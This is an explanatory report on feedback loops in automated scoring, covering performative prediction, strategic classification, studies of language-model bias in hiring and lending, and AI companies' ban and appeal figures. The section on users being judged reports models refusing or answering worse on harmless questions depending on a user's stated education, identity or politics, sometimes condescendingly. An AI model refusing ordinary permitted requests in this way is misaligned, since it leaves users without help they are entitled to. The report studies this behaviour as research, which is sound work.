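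Suppose that 10% of a group of borrowers would default at a bank's lowest interest rate, and that each percentage point of predicted risk raises the interest rate enough to add half a percentage point to the share who default. The bank predicts 10%, and 15% default. It retrains its model and predicts 15%, and 17.5% default. The predictions approach 20%, which would be accurate because 10 plus half of 20 is 20. Perdomo and colleagues call this a stable point. The model is the best fit to the data that its own use produces, so retraining leaves it unchanged. At that point the bank's forecast is correct, but half of the defaults are caused by the higher interest rates it charges.

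In symbols, θ stands for the model's settings, D(θ) for the distribution of cases that results from using the model, and ℓ(z; θ) for the loss, meaning the penalty for error on a case z. A model θ* is stable when

θ* = the θ that minimises the average of ℓ(z; θ) over cases z from D(θ*)

Perdomo and colleagues prove that repeated retraining converges to a single stable point if

ε < γ ÷ β

- ε, the sensitivity, limits how far the data shift for a given change in the model.
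- γ measures how sharply the loss curves upward as the model moves away from the best one. It must be above zero, a property called strong convexity.
- β limits how fast the slope of the loss changes when the model or the data change.

Each round of retraining multiplies the distance from the stable point by at most εβ/γ. In the lending example, with squared error as the loss, γ and β are both 2 and ε is ½, so the distance halves each time. If each predicted point added a full point of defaults, ε would be 1 and the condition would fail. Predictions would climb by ten points a round until they reached 100%.

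In some systems, retraining never reaches a stable model. In one of Perdomo and colleagues' examples, an event always happens when the model gives it a probability below one-half and never happens otherwise, so retraining switches the prediction between 0 and 1 forever. Fraud might behave like this if thieves attacked whenever a platform relaxed its checks and left whenever it tightened them. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), a survey of the field, notes that convergence is not guaranteed if any of the theorem's assumptions fails. The theorem generally does not cover neural networks because they lack the required convexity.

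Khorsandi, Gupta and Mofakhami (2024) show in *Tight Lower Bounds and Improved Convergence in Performative Prediction* that retraining converges on a broader class of problems when it uses data collected under earlier models as well as the latest one. But convergence does not undo the harm. In the lending example, the average squared error is 0.16 at the stable point. It would be 0.10 if the bank predicted no risk, because everyone would then get the lowest rate and only 10% would default. Retraining alone would not lead the bank to that prediction. To find it, the bank would have to try different interest rates on similar borrowers and compare the results.

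The self-fulfilling bank is a thought experiment. In their numerical test, Perdomo and colleagues used real credit histories but simulated how borrowers reacted to the score. These simulated reactions changed the borrowers' data without changing whether they defaulted.

A decision can also change a person's future score. *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning* (Liu, Dean and colleagues, 2018) models a bank whose loans raise borrowers' credit scores if they repay and lower them if they default. Suppose repayment adds 50 points and default subtracts 100. A borrower with a 60% chance of repaying then loses 10 points on average (0.6 × 50 − 0.4 × 100). A rule that makes the bank approve two groups at equal rates can therefore lower the average score of the group it was meant to help, if the extra loans go to borrowers like this one. Under the paper's assumptions, a profit-maximising bank would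 not lower the group's average, because the bank loses money on defaults too. Fairness rules are less likely to cause this harm if the bank has been underestimating how often the disadvantaged group repays.

Liu and colleagues used real credit scores from 2003 but modelled how those scores later changed instead of observing the changes. They also assumed that a refusal leaves a person's score unchanged. That assumption suits platforms poorly. Airbnb, for example, counts time on the platform and past positive reviews, which a guest cannot earn while excluded. Over time, a wrongly refused newcomer falls behind accepted newcomers.

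### Adapting to the score

Some people respond to scoring by changing their data instead of their conduct. In *Strategic Classification*, Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues (2015) imagine a school that favours children from homes with many books, because such children tend to do well. Parents could respond by buying an attic full of unread books. The paper models the problem as a game in which a player called Jury publishes a rule, and a player called Contestant then alters the data if acceptance is worth more than the alteration costs. Jury knows these costs and chooses the rule with Contestant's response in mind.

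Suppose sellers with at least 50 reviews are trustworthy and those with fewer are not. Any seller can attract an extra review with a $1 discount, and access to the platform is worth $20. If the platform requires 50 reviews, a seller with 31 can get in by spending $19. If it requires 69, a seller with 49 would have to spend $20 and gain nothing, while one with 50 can still get in for $19. The stricter rule separates the two kinds of seller perfectly, but a trustworthy seller with 50 reviews now pays $19 for access that used to be free.

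*The Social Cost of Strategic Classification* (Milli, Miller and colleagues, 2018) defines social burden as the average effort or money a deserving person must spend to be accepted. It proves that any gain in accuracy from guarding against people's adaptation to the rule increases this burden. The proof assumes that people must spend more to look like someone with better prospects, and nothing to look worse. The burden is heavier for a group whose deserving members start with lower scores or must spend more on each improvement, and under fairly mild conditions the gap between groups widens as the rule gets stricter.

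Milli and colleagues analysed 301,536 American credit scores and found that black borrowers who repaid their loans tended to have lower scores than white borrowers who repaid. They measured that difference, but had to assume how difficult it is to raise a score by one point, so the size of the burden is hypothetical. They suggest that an operator weigh the burden against accuracy and choose a threshold between one that ignores how people adapt to scoring and one that fully counters it. The operator could also drop signals that are hard for people to supply and add little accuracy.

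People certainly do adapt to scoring. Milli and colleagues point to creditworthy Americans who open credit lines to improve their scores, and to self-published romance writers who traded tips on gaming Amazon's book recommendations. Hardt and colleagues tested their defence against gaming on real review spam from Apontador, a Brazilian social network, but they modelled the gaming itself. In that test, the defence outperformed a standard classifier even when spammers did only a little gaming.

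An operator could keep its scoring rule secret instead of making it stricter. Hardt and colleagues object that details leak and that outsiders can often infer a rule from its decisions, though they accept that some classifiers may need secrecy to work well. *Strategic Classification in the Dark* (2021) adds that if people misjudge a secret rule, an operator that designed it for people who understand it may get unexpected results. Operators still have a case for hiding the signals that are easiest to fake, but a weaker case for hiding signals that an honest person could correct and an abuser could not.

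### What it costs to break the loops

An operator can ignore a few of its own flags at random to fill the gap left by selective labels. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) explains that the feedback loop through the training data disappears when a case enters that data regardless of the decision. Monedo's randomly approved loans served this purpose.

In the earlier example, a missed abuser cost the platform $100, and a wrong block cost it $10 and the customer $90. If that platform lets through 200 randomly chosen flagged people, about 95 will be abusers and 105 will be honest. It loses about $9,500 to abuse and keeps about $1,000 in profit, for a net cost of roughly $8,500. In return, it can estimate the share of honest people among those it flags to within about seven percentage points, provided the abuse is detected. The honest customers gain about $9,400, so the trial produces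 a net gain for the platform and customers combined, even though the platform loses money.

Such an experiment is an acceptable risk when the abuse is a fake free trial, but it is reckless for attempts to write malware. For dangerous requests, an operator can instead keep the blocks in place and reinvestigate a random sample of them. This audit is safer but less conclusive, because investigators cannot always establish what a blocked person would have done.

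Finding missed abusers takes more work. The example platform has 981,100 unflagged accounts, of which 1,000 are abusive. A random audit of 10,000 of them would cost $50,000, at $5 an account, and find about ten abusers. That result would be compatible with anything from about 500 to 1,800 missed abusers across the platform. An operator could get a more precise estimate for the same money by sampling higher-scoring accounts at a higher rate and weighting the results to correct for the uneven sampling, as long as every account had some chance of selection.

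*When Can Fraud Operations Authorize Automation?* (2026) uses random audits to decide which cases software may approve or block without a human. It sets limits on the risk of wrong actions, the age of the audit evidence and the reviewers' total workload. These limits can conflict. Fraud may take time to surface, so an operator that waits for reliable outcomes must rely on older evidence, and fraudsters may have changed their methods since.

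Deleting old flags is simpler, but it does not correct uneven scrutiny. Ensign and colleagues tested this by giving each record in their urn model a 1% chance of being deleted each day. The simulated patrols still ended up in one area, because the new records came from the same uneven patrols. Deletion also removed the older records that had occasionally led the simulation to send an officer to the neglected area.

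Expiry helps the individual more. Once an old mistake stops counting against someone, they can start to build a good record, which matters more if many services share one score. But expiry also lets banned abusers return. With the same figures as before, the operator breaks even only if ten honest people return for every abuser, though one is enough if the customers' losses are counted too. The more harm each abuser does, the more honest people must return to offset it, so an operator could reasonably let a flag for free-trial abuse expire much sooner than one for using stolen cards.

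## Experiments on how AI models and people judge trustworthiness

Most of the evidence for feedback loops so far comes from theory and simulation. *Large Language Models Develop Novel Social Biases Through Adaptive Exploration* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment that produced one in language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. The researchers, from Princeton University and the University of Chicago, had each model play a hiring consultant in a fictional city. In each of 40 rounds, the model was given one vacancy, such as doctor or janitor, and four applicants, one from each of four invented groups called the Tufa, Aima, Reku and Weki. It picked one applicant, was told at once whether the hire succeeded, and earned a point if it did. It was never told how the other three would have done, so the task was a small example of the selective labels problem.

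Every applicant has a 90% chance of success at every job, though the model isn't told this. Its expected score is 36 points whomever it picks. But if it hires once from each group, there is a 34% chance that at least one of the four hires fails (1 − 0.9⁴). If the model then avoids that group, it never gathers the evidence that would show the group is as good as the others.

Wu and colleagues sorted the jobs into four classes, according to how warm and how competent people consider those who do them. They then measured how unevenly each group's hires fell across the classes:

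stratification = 2 − the average, over the four groups, of −Σ p log₂ p

Here p is the share of a group's hires in each class. The index is 0 if every group's hires are spread equally over the classes and 2 if each group works in only one class. People who played the game averaged 0.84, which is the index for a group with 70% of its hires in one class, 20% in a second and 10% in a third. The leading models averaged 1.39, which is the index for a group with 85% in one class and 15% in another.

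| Who chose | Stratification |
|---|---|
| Random assignment | 0.25 |
| People | 0.84 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B, reasoning before each answer | 0.89 |
| Leading models, average | 1.39 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 1.41 |
| Claude Sonnet 4, answering directly | 1.79 |
| OpenAI o3 | 1.83 |

Random assignment scores above zero because each group gets only about ten hires, which are rarely spread evenly. The researchers tested 16 models and ran 30 games for each combination of model and prompt style. Newer and larger models stratified more than their predecessors, and Claude Sonnet 4's index was more than eight times that of the older Claude 3 Haiku. Wu and colleagues suggest that stronger models draw more precise inferences from past results, so they follow early successes more closely.

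The models mostly learned these prejudices during play. Prejudices from training would have put the same groups in the same jobs game after game, but the pairings varied about as much as they did among people. Claude Sonnet 4 was a partial exception, because its pairings were much more consistent when it answered without reasoning first. The group names or their order on the list may therefore have influenced it.

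The human figures come from *Costly Exploration*, the psychology experiment that introduced the game. Its supplement, *Costly Exploration Produces Stereotypes with Dimensions of Warmth and Competence*, describes 403 American participants, who received $3 plus a cent per point. About half chose whom to hire, while the rest watched a "mayor" choose at random. Afterwards everyone rated the groups. Ratings of status and cooperation differed about 28% less among those who watched random choices, and ratings of warmth and competence about 18% less. Because these participants also made no choices themselves, this comparison alone doesn't prove that lopsided hiring caused the stereotypes.

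A further experiment tested remedies with 807 people, all of whom chose for themselves whom to hire. One remedy was a bonus of 1 ÷ (1 + n) points, where n is the number of times the player has already hired from that group for that class of job. The bonus made people's hiring almost as varied as random choice had in the first experiment. Wu and colleagues gave models the same bonus, and nearly all of them then stratified less than random assignment would, though Gemini 2.5 Flash remained biased. Asking the models to be fair helped less, and raising the randomness of their answers made little difference. The bonus is a strong intervention, though, because the first hire from a group earns an extra point, as much as a success. If the groups really differed in ability, the bonus could also reduce the number of successful hires.

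The game probably exaggerates what would happen when an agent hires real people, because the model knows nothing about an applicant except a group name. Wu and colleagues tested this with a similar task in which models resettled refugees from little-known ethnic groups. Adding each person's age and education cut the index by 0.70 on average and brought most models close to random assignment, though Gemini and Claude still had indices of around 0.6. Adding hair colour and tattoo shape cut the index by 0.42. Harder jobs also lowered the index. With a 10% success rate, Llama 4 Maverick's index fell to 0.31 if it reasoned before answering, but was still 1.23 if it didn't.

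### What makes a model trust a person

The hiring game tests judgements of ability, but a lender or a parent also wants to know whether someone is honest and means well. In *A Closer Look at How Large Language Models "Trust" Humans*, Lerman and Dover (2025) studied three traits that psychologists treat as the basis of trust: competence, integrity and benevolence. They described a person to models from OpenAI and Google, then prompted the models to decide how much to lend the person for a new business, how much to donate to their charity, how many hours to leave a child with them, how many days to travel with them as a guide, or how far to trust them as a senior manager.

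Each description presented each trait as high or low and gave the person's sex, age and religion, which produced 144 combinations. Five models judged every combination 12 times in each of the five scenarios, for 43,200 runs. About 1,000 people, roughly 200 per scenario, answered the same questions about some of the combinations.

The table shows how each factor changed the loan, in dollars, with the other factors held constant. The first three rows give the effect of a one-point increase in the model's or participant's rating of the person on a five-point scale. An asterisk marks an effect that could easily be due to chance.

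| | GPT-5 | GPT-4o mini | o3-mini | Gemini 2 Flash | Gemini 1.5 Pro | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competence | +16,500 | +5,900 | +17,600 | +7,200 | +10,800 | +4,100 |
| Integrity | +9,900 | +4,800 | +10,300 | +11,500 | +14,000 | +8,900 |
| Benevolence | −1,900 | −500 | −5,600 | +500* | −1,300* | −7,500 |
| Man, not woman | +5,400 | +2,700 | +7,300 | +1,900 | +7,700 | −4,300* |
| Aged 60, not 20 | +23,200 | +16,600 | +34,700 | +10,800 | +14,500 | −4,200* |
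| Muslim, not Christian | −6,200 | −5,000 | −600* | −300* | +900* | +3,700* |
| Jewish, not Christian | +3,000* | +1,700 | +13,900 | +2,600 | +13,100 | +4,500* |

Competence and integrity raised the loan for every model and for people. Benevolence tended to lower it, perhaps because a generous borrower is less likely to put profit first. The age effects were very large. Being 60 instead of 20 added $16,600 to GPT-4o mini's loan, while describing the borrower as competent raised the model's competence rating by about 2.2 points, which added roughly $12,800. A lender might defend some preference for older borrowers, since older founders tend to have more experience, but that argument doesn't justify a preference based on religion.

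The effect of demographic factors depended as much on the decision as on the model. In the babysitting scenario, no demographic factor changed any model's answer by more than about 15 minutes. Lerman and Dover also found that people who rated someone as honest tended to rate them as kind and capable too, while the models rated the three traits more separately. A model may therefore be less likely than a person to let one good impression affect its other ratings, though it gives more weight to age or sex.

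Lerman and Dover conclude that the models had stronger and more systematic demographic biases than people, but the loan experiment could easily have missed a human bias. It had about 1,700 runs per model but only 201 human answers, which also varied far more. The loans also had no correct amount, so the experiment couldn't measure the accuracy of either the models or the people.

Because the descriptions differed only in the details under test, the experiment can show that the word "male" caused a larger loan, but not how often real lenders let a language model see an applicant's sex or how much borrowers lose as a result. Stanford University's *AI hiring tools show racial bias* (2026) describes an analysis of 4 million applications screened by an AI tool. For many job postings, the tool recommended white candidates at higher rates than Black and Asian ones. Field records like these cover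 real outcomes, but they make it harder to tell which detail of an application affected the recommendation.

### When the user is the one being judged

*TrustMI* (Lasnier, Froger and colleagues, 2026) showed that changing the internal activity of six open models makes them more or less willing to rely on a user's unverified claims. Earlier researchers had to infer this kind of trust from the models' answers alone, usually by adding a short biography of a fictional user and counting refusals.

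*ChatGPT Doesn't Trust Chargers Fans* (Li, Chen and Saphra, 2024) used more than 225,000 requests to test how refusals by GPT-3.5, the model then behind the free version of ChatGPT, varied with what users said about themselves. Political views had the clearest effect. The model refused conservative requests, such as a request for an argument against public healthcare, 44% of the time for users who called themselves conservative and 76% of the time for liberals. It refused liberal requests 68% of the time for conservatives and 40% for liberals. It also treated American football fans as more conservative if their team had a more conservative fan base, and it refused requests from Los Angeles Chargers fans at consistently high rates.

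When users asked for dangerous or illegal information, the model refused younger, female and Asian-American users more often. These results are less certain because the wording of the users' biographies may explain some of the apparent demographic bias. ChatGPT wrote the biographies, five for each group, and refusal rates differed significantly between two sets for the same ethnic group, though not for political requests. The researchers also kept only requests that the model refused for some users and not others, so the gaps would be smaller across everything people ask.

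*LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users* (Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara, 2024) instead tested GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3 8B on harmless questions, 817 about common misconceptions and 1,000 from science exams. On the misconception questions, all three models were less accurate when the user's biography described someone with little education or poor English. Claude refused to answer almost 11% of questions from users with both disadvantages, compared with 3.61% when there was no biography. The other two models refused these users no more often than other users.

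Claude's refusals seem to have had two causes. It declined some questions about nuclear power, weapons and drugs from less educated users from Iran or Russia, which looks like suspicion. In other cases it told users that a question lay outside their life experience, which shows a low opinion of their ability. When the researchers read through the refusals, they found condescending or mocking language in about 44% of Claude's responses to less educated users. Both kinds of refusal leave the user without an answer, though false positives in fraud systems usually come from suspicion.

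More recent tests suggest that these patterns differ between models. *No for Some, Yes for Others* (2025) found that the choice of model affected unwarranted refusals more than the task, the user's described identity or the wording of the prompt. Newer model families mostly refused less, although newer versions of Google's Gemma refused more. *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026) studied the groups mentioned in a prompt, regardless of who the user was. After adjusting for how toxic the prompts were, it found gaps in refusal rates between groups of up to about 1.2% in Llama 3 8B and 2.2% in Teuken, a regionally specialised model. These gaps are small on average, but some of the refusals were absurd. For example, Llama refused to respond to a user who wrote only that Judaism was their heritage and identity.

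*Dialect vs Demographics* (Haq and Saldías, 2026) tested whether models react to what users say about themselves or to how they write. Haq and Saldías gave 2,219 prompts about gender, race, religion and politics to Gemma 3 12B and Qwen3-VL 8B. Stating that the user was a Black man increased refusals. Writing the instruction in African American Vernacular English, with no stated identity, nearly eliminated refusals, though the answers were more negative in tone. The dialect prompts were synthetic and chattier than the standard ones, so informality may have contributed to the effect.

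The evidence on health disclosures is similarly mixed. *Differential Harm Propensity in Personalized LLM Agents* (2026) compared the same tasks with no user biography and with a biography that disclosed a mental health condition. Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 refused more often with the disclosure, even when the task was harmless. But adding the disclosure to an existing biography generally made no statistically reliable difference. Much of the effect may come from giving the model any personal information about the user.

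These biographies are artificial, since few people introduce themselves before asking a science question. But a chatbot that remembers past conversations can build a similar profile from them. The cues are also a weak defence against misuse, because an abuser can easily invent a dialect or a favourite team, and honest users have no reason to hide theirs.

### Stars, thumbs and pay

Customers who rate gig workers also have biases. In *Scale dichotomization reduces customer racial discrimination and income inequality*, Botelho, Jun and colleagues (2025) studied a gig platform that replaced five-star ratings with thumbs up or thumbs down. According to JBHE's *How Different Rating Systems Affect the Racial Earning Gap in Gig Work*, non-white workers averaged 4.72 stars and white workers 4.79 in nearly 70,000 ratings under the old system. Because of their lower ratings, non-white workers earned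 91 cents for every dollar that white workers earned. The earnings gap disappeared after the switch, according to Rice Business.

A difference of 0.07 stars is small, equivalent to 7 in every 100 customers giving a non-white worker four stars for work that would have earned a white worker five. But the platform paid workers according to rating brackets, so losing a tenth of a star or less could move someone into a lower bracket. This is another example of the threshold problem, in which a small bias in the signal can cause a large difference in outcome for people near a cutoff.

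Thumbs ratings might help because a mildly prejudiced customer who gives four stars instead of five will probably still choose thumbs up. They would not help with customers hostile enough to give one star, who will choose thumbs down. Fewer than 2 such customers in 100 could also produce the 0.07 gap. The earnings gap closed, which suggests that most of the bias was mild.

The pay result compares periods before and after the switch, so other changes on the platform could have contributed, including any change in how ratings determined pay. Follow-up experiments support the explanation that the scale itself mattered. The Institute for Gender and the Economy reports that participants with stronger racist beliefs were less likely to rate minority workers poorly with thumbs up or down than with stars. Telling people to judge only whether the work was good or bad also reduced bias, even on a five-star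 scale. A platform could therefore try changing its instructions before replacing its rating system.

The simpler scale loses detail. Murray, writing for Rice Business, reports the researchers' reply that 85% of customers already give five stars, so the extra precision is mostly an illusion. That is fair for the typical rating, but the other 15% may include honest complaints about mediocre work, and a thumbs-up would hide many of them. Losing this detail is easier to justify when a platform uses ratings to decide pay than when it uses them to spot dangerous workers. For the second purpose, it can ask customers about safety separately.

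### Human review and appeals

Human reviewers may not be a reliable safeguard against biased software. The University of Washington (2025) describes an experiment in which people chose job candidates with or without AI recommendations. Participants showed little bias on their own, but when the AI was severely biased, they followed its picks around 90% of the time. Bias dropped by 13% when participants first took a test intended to detect subconscious associations.

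The figure comes from hiring recommendations, so it may not apply to fraud flags, but it shows how little a deferential reviewer could add. In the earlier example, software flagged 9,000 abusers and 9,900 honest users. If reviewers confirmed 90% of flags regardless of merit, the platform would ban 8,100 abusers and 8,910 honest people. It would ban fewer people than if it acted on every flag, but abusers would still make up 48% of those banned. To avoid this, a platform could have reviewers assess the evidence themselves before they see the software's conclusion.

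An appeal lets the accused person add evidence, but it may not make the process feel fairer. *At the End of the Day Facebook Does What It Wants* (Vaccaro, Sandvig and Karahalios, 2020) reports a large online experiment on social media moderation that compared several forms of appeal with no appeal. None of them improved participants' views of the decision's fairness, accountability or trustworthiness. In their written appeals, participants objected to the decision itself, but also to the use of automation and the platform's inconsistency, which reviewing one case again cannot fix.

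*Let Them Down Easy!* (2025) asked Americans to play a well-meaning or malicious user and react to different refusals from a chatbot. The form of the refusal affected their opinion more than any other factor tested. They preferred partial compliance, where the chatbot helps with part of the request, but current models rarely refuse this way. The participants read single, prewritten exchanges and had nothing at stake, unlike someone who has lost an account or a week's pay.

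People can also feel fairly treated and still get the wrong result, for example when a polite refusal leaves a mistake in place. Appeals corrected mistakes in Michigan, and an appeal can do this even if it satisfies nobody.

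## What AI companies and online platforms report about bans and appeals

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, publishes half-yearly counts of the accounts it bans, the appeals it receives and the bans it reverses. Anthropic (2025) reported 1.1 million bans for the second half of 2024, the first period in the series, and Anthropic (2026) reported 11.4 million for the first half of 2026. The last three columns of the table are calculated from Anthropic's rounded figures in the first three.

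| Period | Bans | Appeals | Reversals | Appeals per 100 bans | Overturn rate | Reversals per 10,000 bans |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| July–December 2024 | 1,100,000 | 36,000 | 1,500 | 3.3 | 4.2% | 14 |
| January–June 2025 | 690,000 | 35,000 | 1,000 | 5.1 | 2.9% | 14 |
| July–December 2025 | 1,450,000 | 52,000 | 1,700 | 3.6 | 3.3% | 12 |
| January–June 2026 | 11,400,000 | 398,000 | 42,000 | 3.5 | 10.6% | 37 |

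About 3% or 4% of appeals succeeded until the end of 2025, compared with more than 10% in the first half of 2026. Bans and appeals each rose nearly eightfold from the second half of 2025 to the first half of 2026, and reversals rose about 25-fold.

If every reversal was correct, Anthropic wrongly banned at least 42,000 accounts in those six months. If the roughly 11 million bans that nobody appealed were wrong as often as the appealed ones, the total would be about 1.2 million. As in Michigan, no one can determine the true number from the appeal figures alone.

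### Why reversals rose in 2026

Stripe reports a lot of multi-account abuse at AI companies, but a wave of fake accounts would not by itself explain the number of appeals. If the extra 10 million bans had all hit fake accounts whose owners never appealed, appeals would have stayed near 52,000, or about 0.5 for every 100 bans. The actual rate was 3.5, almost the same as before. Either many of the newly banned accounts belonged to real people, or the owners of fake accounts appealed too, which they could do easily with software. In the second case, the higher overturn rate would be hard to explain unless reviewers let many of those owners back in.

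Region rules might also help explain the jump in the overturn rate, because Anthropic offers its services only in certain countries. In August 2025, Anthropic (2025) named only breaches of its Usage Policy as grounds for a ban. In January 2026, Anthropic (2026) added breaches of its terms of service and its Supported Region Policy. Anthropic's help page on appeals also lists opening an account from an unsupported location. Under such a rule, Anthropic could ban a customer who signed up while travelling, and that customer could often prove where they live. However, the new wording already appeared with the figures for late 2025, when the overturn rate was still 3.3%, so the wording alone can't explain the jump. Tougher enforcement of the region rule in 2026 could explain it.

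Stricter detection would explain why bans, appeals and the overturn rate all rose together. Anthropic's *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026) describes how the company detects violations using classifiers, which are Claude models prompted or trained to spot a particular kind of misuse. Several can monitor a conversation at once. Adding classifiers or lowering their thresholds would produce more bans, and more of the people banned could be honest. One classifier looks for child sexual abuse images that no database has yet recorded, but child safety cannot explain the scale of the increase. Anthropic made 15,079 child-safety reports in the first half of 2026, which would account for about 0.1% of all bans even if each report led to one.

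More careful review of appeals would raise the overturn rate but not the number of bans. If that explains the higher rate in 2026, thousands of honest users may have lost their appeals in the second half of 2025, when Anthropic reversed about 1,700 bans. At the 2026 rate, it would have reversed about 5,500. Growth in the number of customers would raise the number of bans but not the overturn rate.

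Stricter detection, whether deliberate or caused by a faulty rule, is the simplest explanation, but a combination of changes could have had the same effect. Anthropic's totals are not detailed enough to distinguish between these possibilities. The company does not break down its bans by reason or country, or say how many accounts belonged to the same person, how many decisions software made alone, or how long appeals took. A breakdown by reason would help most. For example, if most of the reversals involved region bans, they would reveal little about how well Anthropic detects dangerous requests.

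### What other companies publish

OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* page gives worldwide totals for government data requests and child-safety reports, but not for bans or appeals. OpenAI also reports under the Digital Services Act (DSA), an EU law that requires online services to publish figures on how they moderate content, but those reports cover only users in the EU. According to OpenAI's *2025 EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report Cover Letter*, the company counts warnings as suspensions and may record several actions for one piece of content, so adding up the suspensions would overstate how many people lost access.

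According to the report for 2024, OpenAI uses software to track each account's violations and send warnings, and repeated misuse can lead to closure. OpenAI states that human reviewers typically make the individual findings that can lead to a closure, and that a human handles any appeal. In its discussion of error rates, the report describes staff training and a 42% improvement in a content classifier on an internal test, but it gives no error rate for closed accounts. In *Transparency & content moderation* (2026), OpenAI says only that it "may notify" users of its reasons.

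OpenAI will soon have to disclose more. The European Commission designated ChatGPT a very large online search engine on August 31, 2026, and stricter duties apply from January 2027, according to Slaughter and May's *ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox join the DSA big leagues* (2026). But Tech Policy Press' *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* notes that the designation concerns ChatGPT's search function, so it may not lead to figures on bans from the chatbot as a whole.

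Google, Microsoft and X, the social network that merged with xAI in 2025, publish error rates for automated moderation on social media. These rates cover posts and ads, not bans from the companies' AI assistants (Gemini, Copilot and Grok). *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci, 2026) compared eight networks' EU reports for the second half of 2025, the first to use a common template. The table shows what five of the networks reported about themselves. Google owns YouTube, Microsoft owns LinkedIn, and Meta owns Facebook and Instagram.

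| Network | Precision | Detection rate |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 96% | 52% |
| Instagram | 97% | 73% |
| LinkedIn | 98% | 87% |
| X | 99.8% | 98.7% |
| YouTube, users' content | 86% | 0.15% |
| YouTube, ads | 96% | 99.96% |

YouTube also reported 98.9% accuracy for users' content, despite a detection rate close to zero. Together, its three figures imply that about 1.1% of the items broke the rules, so a system that flagged nothing would have been just as accurate. YouTube may have measured detection in an unusual way, since a system that missed almost all violations would be of little use. X's near-perfect detection rate is also hard to interpret, because a network can calculate that rate only if it has a good estimate of the violations it missed.

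Trujillo and colleagues found further reason for caution when they compared the reports with an EU database in which platforms must record each moderation decision. YouTube reported about 30 million actions it took on its own initiative against user content that broke its terms, but the database held about 170,000. LinkedIn reported 4 million, compared with 150,000 in the database. X reported nearly 21 million, and the database held none. A company's reports under the same law can therefore differ even on how often it acted, though these gaps don't prove that the error rates are wrong.

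Meta has a better way to measure wrongful removals than counting appeals. According to Meta's *Precision* (2025), reviewers re-examine a sample of the content Meta acted against and label each item as a violation or not. Sometimes two people label the same item, and a third settles any disagreement. Unlike Anthropic's overturn rate, the sample can include removals that nobody appealed. But Meta treats its own reviewers' labels as correct, so if they misapply a rule in the same way as the original system, the measurement would miss the error.

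For the third quarter of 2025, Meta reported precision of more than 90% on Facebook and more than 87% on Instagram, in a statement quoted by Social Media Today. It also reported that it had wrongly removed less than 0.1% of all content. The second figure looks much better because it is a share of all posts, and Meta took no action on the vast majority of them. A rate just below 0.1% could still mean almost 100 million wrongful removals for every 100 billion posts. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) adds that a bug briefly more than doubled the number of false positives in late 2025. All these figures concern content, so they don't show how often Meta closes the wrong account.

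Overturn rates are a poor basis for comparing companies. Automattic, which owns the blogging service Tumblr, approved 42% of appeals from users in the EU, or 47% if duplicates are excluded. That is at least four times Anthropic's rate, but Automattic's figure includes appeals about individual posts as well as whole accounts. A service that mostly bans automated accounts could have a lower overturn rate than one that mostly reviews blog posts, even if both were equally careful.

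### Wrongful suspensions at OpenAI, Google and Meta

On June 5, 2026, OpenAI suspended some accounts by mistake. Pulsetic's *Some users may experience issues accessing OpenAI accounts* (2026) reproduces the company's status log. OpenAI began investigating at 1:26 p.m. and marked the incident resolved at 4:09 p.m., but it was still finding affected users five hours later. It closed the case the next morning, nearly 17 hours after the investigation began. In the log, OpenAI rated the incident as minor and did not state how many accounts were affected.

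A complaint on OpenAI's forum illustrates how an appeal could backfire in such an incident. The user, Madbaron (2026), in *Banned for no reason, terrible support*, believed the mass suspension had caught their account. They appealed at once and lost, and wrote that OpenAI then restored everyone who had not appealed. OpenAI's staff replied that the company had banned this account a day before the mass suspension and that specialists had reviewed the case manually. (The reply dates the event to July 5, but the status log shows June 5.)

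The thread does not show whether the ban was wrong. According to the staff reply, OpenAI's support team cannot reverse a final appeal decision or start a second review. If an honest user's appeal fails before the company discovers a fault, that user could be worse off than someone who waited to appeal. OpenAI could prevent this by automatically reopening every appeal it rejected while the fault was active.

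Google's mistake in November 2026 could have done more damage, because a Google account often holds a person's email and photos and is used to reset passwords for other services. *A Google account ban just went viral* (Sharma, 2026) describes how a developer called Noah lost a secondary account while trying to complete an identity check for Antigravity, Google's coding app. Google called the suspension "a mistake on our part", blamed its automated defences against account hijacking, and restored the account within a day. Noah had an audience of millions, as did Peter Steinberger, whose Claude account was restored within hours of a viral post. A Google DeepMind employee had also publicly promised Noah a fix.

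Many developers took the case as proof that they could lose their email for misusing Gemini. Google denied this, saying that it normally warns such users first and then disables only the service they misused. But a second complaint suggests that a restriction on one Google service can spread to others. Developer Ed Andersen wrote that Google froze his payments account after he tried to buy food with his phone, and that the freeze then stopped his advertising income and suspended monetization of his YouTube channel. His account doesn't show how common this is, but the more services depend on one account, the more a person could lose from a single false positive.

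It is reasonable for Google to act quickly when it suspects an account has been hijacked, because a thief can use a stolen email account to reset passwords elsewhere. But if the suspicion is correct, the account's owner is a victim who needs a way back in. Google's plan to let more people verify themselves by text message is therefore a sensible second check, though it offers little help to someone who has also lost their phone.

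Meta's account closures show the opposite danger, that a company will blame the owner for what a hijacker did. *Meta's AI moderation is wrongly banning accounts* (Constantin, 2026) summarises a July investigation by The New York Times, *What Happened When Meta Used A.I. to Ban Accounts* (2026). Hackers took over the accounts of Athenia Rodney, who runs the group JuneteenthNY, and Meta deleted the accounts over alleged child exploitation material. Rodney sent identity documents and complained to the FTC, but nothing worked until the newspaper intervened.

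Camille Hanson, who teaches English online with her husband, received a notice in March 2026 that Meta had flagged accounts with nearly a million followers for deletion, citing fraud and deception. Meta rejected her appeal a week later and told her, "You cannot request another review of this decision." According to Notebookcheck, Meta never identified the post at fault, which would have made it difficult for her to answer the accusation.

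Meta's spokesman, Daniel Roberts, told the newspaper that the company's new AI moderation tools make 13% fewer mistakes than human staff and catch 10% more violations, and that Meta's older tools had banned all five accounts the newspaper asked about. If so, those cases are not evidence against the new tools. But Meta's percentages are relative, and without the original error rate they don't show how many mistakes remain. Suppose human staff make 90 correct removals and 10 wrong ones. If "mistakes" means wrongful removals, the new tools would make about 99 correct removals and 8.7 wrong ones. The share of wrong removals would fall modestly, from 10% to about 8%.

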